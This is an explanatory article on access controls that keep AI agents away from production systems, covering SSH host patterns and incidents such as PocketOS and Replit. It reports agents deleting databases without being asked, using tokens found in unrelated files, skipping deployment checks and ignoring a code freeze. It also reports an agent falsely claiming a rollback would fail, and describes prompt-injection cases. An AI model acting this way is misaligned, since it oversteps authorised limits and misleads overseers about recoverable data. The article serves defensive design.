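# Access controls that keep autonomous AI tools away from privileged production systems

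## AI agents, production servers and privileged access

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal set by a user. The actions may be shell commands, file edits, database queries or requests to a cloud provider. Engineers often run agents on the same laptops they use to manage their company's servers, and an agent can access whatever the laptop can access. Access controls for agents are the rules and mechanisms that limit this access, especially to production systems, which are the machines, databases and services that real users or real work depend on.

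Most organisations keep at least one copy of a system in addition to production. A staging copy runs the same software on invented or duplicated data, so a mistake there might take an afternoon to fix, but customers lose nothing. Staging and production can look almost alike from a command line. Their host names may differ by a single word, and the same engineer often has keys to both. Privileged access is the ability to change, delete or reconfigure a system, or to read its protected data, beyond what an ordinary user can do. For example, an engineer who can restart a shopping website's server or delete its table of orders has privileged access, while a shopper using the site does not.

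*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The model itself produces only text. Separate software, called the agent program, runs the commands in that text, returns their output to the model and applies the permission settings. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agent programs.

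### From a prompt to a server

Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the checkout page has been failing since this morning and asks it to fix the problem. The agent program sends the model this message, a list of available tools and some of the project's files. The model replies with a structured request to run a command in one of the tools, the shell. The first few commands probably only read things, such as recent code changes, an error log and a configuration file. The configuration file contains a host name, `web-03.prod.example.com`, and the model next proposes a command that connects to that machine and restarts the checkout service.

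Nothing outside the laptop has changed yet. The agent program checks the proposed command against its permission settings, then refuses it, asks the engineer, passes it to a second model for review, or goes ahead. If it goes ahead, the operating system starts the command under the engineer's own account, with access to the engineer's files, network connection and saved keys. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the program's reach through the terminal as "Any command you could run", which is literally true unless other restrictions apply.

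The connection uses SSH (Secure Shell), the usual way to get a command line on a remote machine. The SSH client on the laptop uses the engineer's private key to sign data unique to this connection. The server checks the signature against the public keys on file for the account, finds a match, opens a session and runs the restart. The exchange doesn't record whether a person or a model chose the command, and the server's log will show the engineer's account. The key is a standing credential, one that stays valid until someone revokes it, although some organisations issue short-lived SSH certificates instead.

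The output of the restart then goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If the page still fails, the model may change the database. Such a chain can run to dozens of actions, according to Anthropic, and only some are easy to undo. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the copy, but these checkpoints do not cover databases, web interfaces or deployments. The agent can therefore move within one task, without slowing down, from steps that a keystroke can undo to steps that only a backup can undo, such as the deletion of production data at the software company PocketOS.

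### The routes into production

SSH is only one way in. An agent program with a shell and a few saved credentials usually has several others.

| Route | What the agent program sends | What the receiving side checks |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | A command for the server's shell | A key or certificate for an account on that machine |
| Database client | Statements that read, change or delete records | A database login and its rights on each table |
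| Cloud command line | A request to create, change or delete machines, disks or networks | A cloud credential and the permissions that go with it |
| Web API | A request to a service over the web | Usually a token inside the request |
| Deployment pipeline | A code change | The right to submit or merge the change |
| Tool server | The name of a tool and its arguments | Whatever the tool server's operator has set up |

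The cloud command line bypasses the server and connects to the control plane, the interface through which a customer creates, changes and deletes infrastructure. An agent with no SSH key for a database server can still delete the server's disk if the cloud credential on the laptop permits it.

An agent that works through a deployment pipeline or a tool server may need no production credential. A deployment pipeline is a program that tests new code and installs it on the live servers, using its own credentials. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists pipelines that use AI agents among the cases a planned project on agent identity might cover. A tool server sits between the agent and another system, such as a database or a ticket tracker, and offers the model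 a set of operations. Most agent programs connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and using outside tools and data.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. According to the review, a growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading data. The count covers published tools and doesn't show how many have been connected to production systems.

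### What a valid key proves

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that request may go ahead. The SSH server in the example authenticated the key correctly, but it authorised the restart only because the account may restart services. Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token shows that a request came from a known source, but not whether the operation fits the current task. They conclude that the model's choice of a tool should count as a proposal that another component must authorise.

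The same gap existed when engineers typed every command themselves, but it did less harm because the person who held the key also knew the task and could judge whether a command belonged to it. When a model picks the commands, having the key no longer ensures that judgement, so something else has to provide it.

The oldest answer is least privilege, the principle that an actor gets only the rights its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, along with complete mediation, the principle that the system checks every access, not just the first. Least privilege can limit an agent to different degrees. The engineer in the example could withhold SSH entirely, permit it to one host, or permit only the restart of one service on that host.

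Setting the right depth of access in advance is hard. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done (GitLab is a site where teams keep code and track problems). Once the user has typed the instruction, the minimal set of rights is easy to define: the agent may open that issue and comment on it, and nothing else. Nobody could have defined that set earlier, and a follow-up request to summarise the issue calls for a different one. "Fix the checkout page" is harder to plan for, since the fault might lie in a configuration file, a stuck process or a database row, and the engineer asked because they did not know which. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

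Administrators often rely on allow lists, which permit only what they name, or deny lists, which permit everything else. If the company adds a server and nobody updates the list, a deny list lets the agent reach the new server at once. An allow list keeps the agent out, which is safer but annoys users, who then tend to ask for wider lists. Anthropic's Claude Code combines allow and deny rules with a third kind that asks the user. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad permission cannot override a specific ban.

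### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program whose access rights can be misused by someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler the right to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user then ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing data.

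Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He considers but rejects having the compiler check for the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files. As with any deny list, someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write the user's output only through a reference the user had supplied.

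An agent that reads outside material while holding an organisation's credentials can be tricked into misusing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every step. Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical case that needs no compromised tool. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent treats that text as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection, and passes the request to a second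 agent without saying that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

Hardy thought the right design could fix his compiler, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that any design can do the same for a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a model processes instructions and data as one stream of text with no built-in boundary between them. He calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to constrain what the system can do with ordinary, deterministic software outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar view by reasoning about probability. In their illustrative example, a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets an attacker get the other 1% through.

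An agent can cause damage even when there is no attacker. In the checkout example, the engineer is authorised to restart the service, but the agent might also delete a table because that seems likely to get the page working. This would be an over-eager action, a step an agent takes to help with the user's goal without the user's authorisation. The database would process this deletion in the same way as one caused by an attacker. Limiting what the credential can delete works against both, whereas a filter for malicious text does nothing about the over-eager one.

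### How an agent differs from a script and from an employee

Companies have let scripts into production for decades. A nightly backup job, for example, runs unwatched with a powerful credential. This is tolerable because the job is a stable program that works on resources chosen beforehand, so a reviewer can read it, list its commands and grant exactly those. A reviewer has no finished program to read for an agent, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as, in effect, writing many programs on the fly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions on another day, so a successful trial proves less for an agent than for a script.

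Employees are also unpredictable and still get production access, but AI agents differ from them in speed and accountability. An engineer who types a destructive command by hand has a moment to reread it, and a colleague may have time to object, while an agent can act faster than anyone can monitor. An employee can explain a decision and lose a job over it. An agent has no job to lose, and when several agents pass work between them, the Australian Cyber Security Centre expects it to be difficult even to establish which one caused an error. Responsibility falls on the people who supplied the credential and the task.

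Every workplace has unwritten rules, such as that the server called `db-old` is the live one, or that no one touches billing on the last day of the month. New employees don't know these rules, which is a good reason not to give them production access on their first day. An agent knows only what is in its files and its current conversation. According to Anthropic, each new Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation, though it does load written project instructions and saved notes. In a long session, the program condenses earlier exchanges to save space and may lose detailed instructions from the start, which could include a warning to stay off production. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in the project's instruction file. This helps with forgetting, but the file is still only text for the model to follow, and Surapani and colleagues insist that a prompt is not enforcement.

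### Which machine, which actor, which action

Any control on an agent's access has to check which machine a request would affect, who or what is making it, and what action it would perform. The SSH server in the checkout example properly checked only the actor, and even then it identified the engineer instead of the agent. A rule that blocks every host under `prod.example.com` restricts which machines the agent can reach, but it blocks reading a log as well as wiping a disk. A read-only database login limits what the agent can do in that database, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a cloud credential in the next folder to delete the machine the database runs on.

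## Why organisations keep agents off production servers

Some operators restrict agents because of the load they put on shared servers, but the usual reason is the damage that one wrong command can do in production. The cause of the damage matters because a control that stops one kind of failure may not stop another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a Claude Code feature in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. It distinguishes four causes: over-eager actions, honest mistakes about what a resource is, prompt injection and misaligned models.

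### Four causes of harm

An over-eager agent might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. In one case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a remote repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. The log also records attempted migrations against a production database. A migration is a script that changes how a database is organised, for example by removing a column. Running one in the wrong place can destroy data or break software that relies on the database. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these attempts succeeded.

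Other cases from the log are more mundane. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. An agent that hit a login error searched configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, an agent reran it with an option that skips the check.

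An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands what a command will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. Such mistakes can be hard to tell apart from over-eagerness, and the cancelled job was arguably both, but the remedies differ. A clear label on a production machine may help an agent that would otherwise take it for staging, but it helps much less if the agent has read the label and still proposes a change to get the task done.

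Prompt injection requires an attacker to plant instructions in something the agent reads. @IT, a Japanese technology site, recounts a case reported by the security company Kaspersky, in which an agent running on a program called OpenClaw read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outside address. If such a key gives access to production servers, the attacker can log in without further help from the agent.

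A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it checks every model it releases. Agents run by AI laboratories did reach outside systems without authorisation during 2026. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* describes one case, in which a Claude model sent invented details of an unsolved murder to a US police website during a test.

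Anthropic blocks the action whatever the cause. The company also warns that auto mode, which lets some over-eager actions through, does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company.

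By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To do so, it used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains. The agent sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, and the API did so without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and Railway's backups of it.

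The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, confirms the main facts. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it the same way as a request from a deployment script. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's web dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, citing the incident as the reason in its changelog.

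Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token gave effectively unlimited access, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and the PocketOS token was the widest kind. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. But the narrower tokens he describes are limited by project or environment, and Crane also complained that tokens weren't limited by operation. By Abdelwahab's description, a token restricted to the production environment, where the custom domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete the production volume.

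Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back. Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, while Abdelwahab says Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data. He explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* and Tom's Hardware also report the recovery. Techzine's article follows Crane's first account closely, so it probably describes the situation before Railway had finished the recovery. Railway very likely recovered the data, but PocketOS and its customers first spent a weekend without it.

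Accounts of the incident also differ on two smaller details. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 25 April, but Crane wrote that it happened on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, so the correct date is 24 April. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote in his post that he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data.

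Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he calls its reply a confession. The model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If that is accurate, PocketOS is a case of both over-eagerness and honest mistake, because the agent took a step nobody had requested and was wrong about what it would destroy. The reply is weak evidence, however, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the command. The reply also quotes a rule against destructive git commands (git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code). A request to delete a disk isn't a git command, so a model could have sent it without breaking this rule.

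### A code freeze at Replit

Unlike the PocketOS agent, an agent made by Replit did not need to look for a token in an incident nine months earlier. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, who was trying out the product. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

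Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the production system. Many companies enforce a freeze technically, for example with a deployment pipeline that blocks new code, but Lemkin's existed only as instructions to the agent. According to @IT, he told the agent 11 times not to make changes, and it still chose to recreate the tables as the cleanest fix.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent had been working in development when it deleted data from the production database. He called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, and it announced better rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it applies even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

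The case also shows how unreliable an agent's account of its own actions can be. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. Anyone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so the people who run the system need to check for themselves what was lost and what can be recovered.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

Lemkin was one man testing a new product, whereas Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is one of the most experienced operators of production systems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had been involved in outages at AWS. The most serious involved Kiro, an agent that Amazon also sells to customers. GeekWire summarises the report, as does The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The report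 relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The outage | A 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| The tool | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and the use of AI was a coincidence |
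| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and no second person had to approve the change | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role, and Kiro asks before acting by default |
| A second event | Another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had a part in a separate outage | No second event affected AWS; the one in question happened elsewhere in Amazon |

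The outage was small by AWS standards. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on cloud services, and Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Reports differ slightly on the timing. According to Reuters, the newspaper placed both events in December, while The Decoder places them in "recent months". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), a public record of the case, gives an approximate date of 15 December.

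The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro carried out the deletion, but says that the role should not have allowed it. The Financial Times also reported that the agent had inherited an operator's permissions. The outage required both an agent that proposed to rebuild the environment and a role that permitted it. Amazon prefers to blame the role, which is in its interest because it sells the agent, but its remedy was sound. It now requires peer review for production access, so a second person must agree whether or not an AI tool is involved.

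Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had removed the reference before a staff meeting to discuss the document. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineering team's error had caused it and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Outsiders can't tell which version of the document was more accurate without the underlying reports.

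### A lost season of Swedish television

In some cases it isn't certain that an agent was involved. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge*, a reality competition due to air on TV4 on 22 November. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim the same morning and included TV4's statement that there had been a "technical breakdown" and that it knew nothing about AI.

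The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* traces how TV4's position hardened over the day. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, which does not rule out a person using an AI tool. By about three in the afternoon, TV4 had concluded that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported the broadcaster's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

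TV4 commissioned the programme, so it isn't a neutral party, and it has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. The story shouldn't count as an AI incident unless someone produces a log or a named witness. Nobody disputes that the edit is gone, that Mastiff's backup failed and that the raw footage survived. Editors will have to redo the whole season, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

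### The case for giving agents access

Organisations also have good reasons to give agents some access to production. When a service fails at night, someone has to wake up, log in, read the errors and work out what changed. An agent can start within seconds and compare logs from many machines faster than a person can open them. Abdelwahab describes an agent that Railway offers its customers for managing services, diagnosing failed deployments and proposing fixes to their code. The agent runs no destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. Railway gives no figures for the time this saves, but the benefit is plausible. Most of it comes from diagnosis, which usually requires only read access.

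An agent with permission to restart a stuck service overnight can save an hour of downtime, but the same permission lets it restart the wrong service. Keeping agents out also has drawbacks. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An engineer who finds the approved route too slow may paste production credentials into the agent's session, which leaves the organisation worse off than if it had given the agent a modest, supervised permission.

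People also delete production databases by mistake. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer made a very similar mistake while trying to fix a database that had two volumes attached in the same place. The customer deleted the volume that held the production data, using the same API request that the PocketOS agent would use, and asked for help on Railway's support forum in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

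On 5 May, after Railway had changed its rule, another customer accidentally deleted a production volume and posted about it in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). This time the support bot could point to an emailed link that would restore the volume within 48 hours. Such a delay protects against both people and agents, as do backups the agent can't reach. Amazon is therefore right that a misconfigured role is dangerous whoever uses it.

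Abdelwahab thinks an agent is riskier than a person with the same role, because a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse while trying to repair the damage. This matches many engineers' experience, but he offers no data for it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, but it didn't offer any data either.

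### Do agents make more mistakes than people?

Published counts of incidents can't show how often AI agents cause damage, because a rate also requires the number of tasks that agents completed without causing harm. The largest count comes from Cyera, which sells security software for data and AI. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, enough to show that the problem goes well beyond a few famous stories. Cyera has a reason to count generously because it sells a product for controlling agents. But most companies don't want to publicise a deleted database, so any collection of known cases probably misses many. The same limits apply to a collection by Docker, which makes software for isolating programs. According to @IT, Docker sorted serious incidents from October 2024 to February 2026 into six categories.

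A fair comparison would start with records of every change to production, including harmless ones, and would mark each as the work of a person or an agent. Many organisations can't tell the two apart because their agents log in with engineers' keys. The people and the agents would also need similar tasks and permissions. If a company gives its agents only simple restarts and leaves difficult database work to senior staff, the agents will look safer than they are. Assigning tasks at random would fix this for tasks that a company is willing to give to either. Whoever judges the outcomes should not know who made the change, and should grade them by severity so that a minute of downtime doesn't count the same as a lost customer database. Anthropic has compared harmful actions in sessions where users approved each command with those in auto mode, but an agent did the work in both, so the comparison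 doesn't show how an engineer working alone would have done.

The comparison would also have to be large, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people cause one serious accident in every 10,000 production changes and agents cause two. A study would then need about 235,000 changes by people and as many by agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few companies make that many comparable changes in a year. Researchers could use fewer changes if they also counted near misses, such as a deletion that a reviewer stopped, provided they recorded them just as carefully for people as for agents.

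The number of accidents depends on how many changes an agent makes as well as its error rate per change, and agents work quickly and in parallel. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per change as an engineer, but ten times as many changes, will on average cause five times as many accidents.

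## Identifying protected machines by host name

A control that keeps agents off production servers must first identify those servers. Many companies put a hint in the host name, so administrators often start with a host pattern, which uses wildcards to select machines by name. For example, `*.prod.example.com` selects every machine whose name ends in `.prod.example.com`, including the web server in the checkout example. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, a guide from the computer science laboratory MIT CSAIL, uses `*.csail.mit.edu` to mark the hosts that agents may reach only under special connection rules.

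A host name pattern takes a minute to write and is easy to read. But it checks only the name, so it protects a production machine only if somebody gave that machine a matching name.

### How a host pattern works

The OpenSSH client, the usual SSH software on Linux and Mac computers, reads host patterns from a configuration file. According to *ssh_config(5)*, the manual page for that file, `*` stands for any run of characters, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one character. The rest of the pattern has to match literally. `db?.prod.example.com` therefore matches `db1` to `db9` in that domain but not `db10`, a gap that is easy to miss until the company has that many databases.

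The configuration file consists of blocks. A block usually starts with a `Host` line that lists one or more patterns, and its settings apply to any machine that matches one of them. An exclamation mark makes an exception: if a machine matches a pattern marked this way, the client skips the block for that machine, even if other patterns on the line match. Wikimedia's *SRE/Production access*, which explains how engineers reach the servers behind Wikipedia, contains this line:

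```
Host *.wmnet *.wikimedia.org !gerrit.wikimedia.org !bast*.wikimedia.org !gitlab.wikimedia.org
```

The settings below it send connections through a jump host, a machine that all remote connections to a protected network must pass through. The jump hosts, whose names start with `bast`, have to be exceptions because the client connects to them directly. The other two exceptions are code servers that use a different key.

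A host list that contains only exceptions matches nothing, so its rule never applies. The manual gives the example of a list containing only `!host1` and `!host2`, which does not match `host3`. To select every host except those two, an administrator has to add `*` to the list.

The order of the blocks matters too. If several matching blocks give different values for the same setting, the client uses the first one it finds, so according to the manual, specific blocks should go near the top and general defaults at the end. The Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous browsing, relies on this in a configuration for its administrators. One block logs them in to a few named servers as ordinary users, and a later block for `*.torproject.org` logs them in as root, the account with full control of a machine. If the blocks were swapped, the administrators would log in to the named servers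 as root too. In Claude Code, a ban always takes precedence regardless of order, so someone who knows one system can easily misread the other.

A comma in a `Host` line can disable the whole block. Another `Host` line on Wikimedia's page separates `*.wikimedia.org` and `*.wmnet` with a comma instead of the space the manual calls for, so the client reads them as one pattern that no real host name matches. The block is supposed to set the user name and turn off password logins, among other things. According to a comment further down the page, the user name shouldn't need repeating in theory but seems to in practice. The comma is the likely reason. Wikimedia's engineers can work around the problem by repeating a line, but in a block meant to keep agents off production, the same mistake would remove the protection, probably without an error message.

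### Command text and actual destination

A permission setting in an agent program may compare a pattern with the text of the model's proposed command. This is simple to set up, but the text does not always contain the machine's full host name. Wikimedia's configuration defines `bast` as an alias for the jump host `bast1003.wikimedia.org`, so `ssh bast` connects to that machine, but a text rule for `*.wikimedia.org` does not match the command. A rule that looks for a host name anywhere in a command can also block commands that do not contact the machine, such as a search for `db1.prod.example.com` in a log file on the laptop.

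It is safer to compare the pattern with the destination than with the name as typed. The SSH client replaces any alias with the name it stands for, may complete a short name, and then looks up the machine's address in the domain name system (DNS). In OpenSSH, `Match originalhost` compares the pattern with the name as typed, while `Match host` compares it with the name after any alias replacement and completion. A rule that protects production should normally use `Match host`.

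OpenSSH does not complete short names itself unless an administrator enables this and lists the domains to search. If the list contains `prod.example.com`, the client expands `db1` to `db1.prod.example.com` and rereads its configuration to apply any blocks for the full name. If the list also contains `test.example.com` and both domains have a `db1`, the engineer reaches the one whose domain is listed first. Companies can avoid this by using different short names in production and test.

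The default settings leave some targets uncompleted:

- With the ordinary setting, `yes`, the client does not complete names for connections that go through a jump host. The setting `always` includes them, but then the laptop has to be able to look up internal names. In an older configuration for Wikimedia's servers, Antoine Musso left that lookup to the network behind the jump host.
- The client assumes that a name with more than one dot is already complete. An address such as `10.20.0.11` has three dots, so the client leaves it alone, and a pattern made from production names will not match it.
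- The client ignores DNS aliases, which give a machine a second name. If `reports.example.com` is an alias for a production database, a rule for `*.prod.example.com` will miss it unless the administrator tells the client to follow such aliases.

### An inventory of ten machines

Suppose a company has five production machines and five others that its agents may use. The table shows which targets a deny list would block if it contained either `*.prod.example.com` or the wider `*prod*` and checked only the target as written. The last two rows are other ways to refer to the first machine.

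| Target as written | What it is | `*.prod.example.com` | `*prod*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db1.prod.example.com` | Production database | Blocks | Blocks |
| `web-03.prod.example.com` | Production web server | Blocks | Blocks |
| `prod-db2.example.com` | Production database | Misses | Blocks |
| `billing.example.com` | Production billing server | Misses | Misses |
| `heron.example.com` | Production backup server | Misses | Misses |
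| `db1.test.example.com` | Test database | Permits | Permits |
| `web-03.test.example.com` | Test web server | Permits | Permits |
| `ci.test.example.com` | Server that tests new code | Permits | Permits |
| `nonprod-web.example.com` | Test web server | Permits | Wrongly blocks |
| `product-docs.example.com` | Scratch copy of the product manual | Permits | Wrongly blocks |
| `db1` | First machine, by its short name | Misses | Misses |
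| `10.20.0.11` | First machine, by its address | Misses | Misses |

The narrow pattern misses `prod-db2.example.com` because `prod` is at the start of the name instead of in the domain. The wider pattern catches that machine but also blocks `product-docs.example.com`, which is unrelated to production, and `nonprod-web.example.com`, which is labeled as non-production. OpenSSH (2026) records a real case of an overly wide pattern in its release notes. When version 10.0 came out in April 2025, the developers warned that it might confuse programs that look for `OpenSSH_1*`, because a pattern written for version 1 also matches version 10.

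The next table counts the errors for these two patterns and for three other rules, using each machine's full name.

| Rule | Production machines missed (of 5) | Other machines wrongly blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `*.prod.example.com` | 3 | 0 |
| Deny `*prod*` | 2 | 2 |
| Deny `*.prod.example.com` and `prod-*.example.com` | 2 | 0 |
| Deny both of those patterns, plus `billing.example.com` and `heron.example.com` | 0 | 0 |
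| Allow only `*.test.example.com` | 0 | 2 |

The narrow pattern makes three errors and `*prod*` makes four, but these totals are misleading because some errors can do much more harm than others. If a rule wrongly blocks the scratch copy of the manual, somebody has to ask for access, whereas an agent could delete the company's billing records if a rule misses the billing server. `*prod*` is therefore better than the narrow pattern alone, but adding `prod-*.example.com` to the narrow pattern is better still.

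A pattern based on the word "prod" won't match `billing` or `heron`, so an administrator has to know about those machines and list them by name. The four deny rules also miss the database when an agent uses the name `db1` or the address `10.20.0.11`, but the allow list blocks both.

### Production names that patterns miss

Published naming rules show that such machines are common. GitLab calls its production environment `gprd` and its staging environment `gstg`, according to its *Accessing the GCP hosts*. Its engineers open a console on the live site by connecting to `gprd-console`, according to *Accessing the Rails Console as an SRE*. The pattern `*prod*` would miss that name because it does not contain "prod". The pattern `gprd-*` would match it, but an administrator who moved to GitLab from another company would have to learn the abbreviation first.

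Limits on the length of host names encourage abbreviations for the environment. Dartmouth's *Naming Convention for Infrastructure Services Managed Servers* asks staff to end each server's name with its environment, so that readers can tell production from non-production. It recommends names under 15 characters, and its template leaves three for the environment, one too few for "prod".

Some host names don't describe what the machine does. The Tor Project used to name machines after species of onion, preferably one whose first letter matched the machine's purpose, so a monitoring server became `monticola.torproject.org`. The Tor Project's *TPA-RFC-6* (2025) deprecates these names in favour of descriptive ones, which are easier for newcomers and work better with many machines. As long as some of the old names remain in use, a rule that looks for a word such as "monitoring" will miss some of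 the machines it is meant to find.

A machine may also have a name outside the expected domain, or more than one name. Musso's configuration used `*.eqiad.wmnet` for most of Wikimedia's production hosts in one data centre, but he had to add `gallium.wikimedia.org` separately because it was in another domain. In a later planning request, Wikimedia described giving physical servers a second address with a name outside `wmnet`. A rule for `*.wmnet` would then cover only one of each server's names.

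### Deny production names or allow test names

The fictional company's deny list of two patterns and two extra names makes no errors until the company adds a production database called `orders-db.example.com`. The deny list misses the new database, while the allow list for `*.test.example.com` keeps agents out of it.

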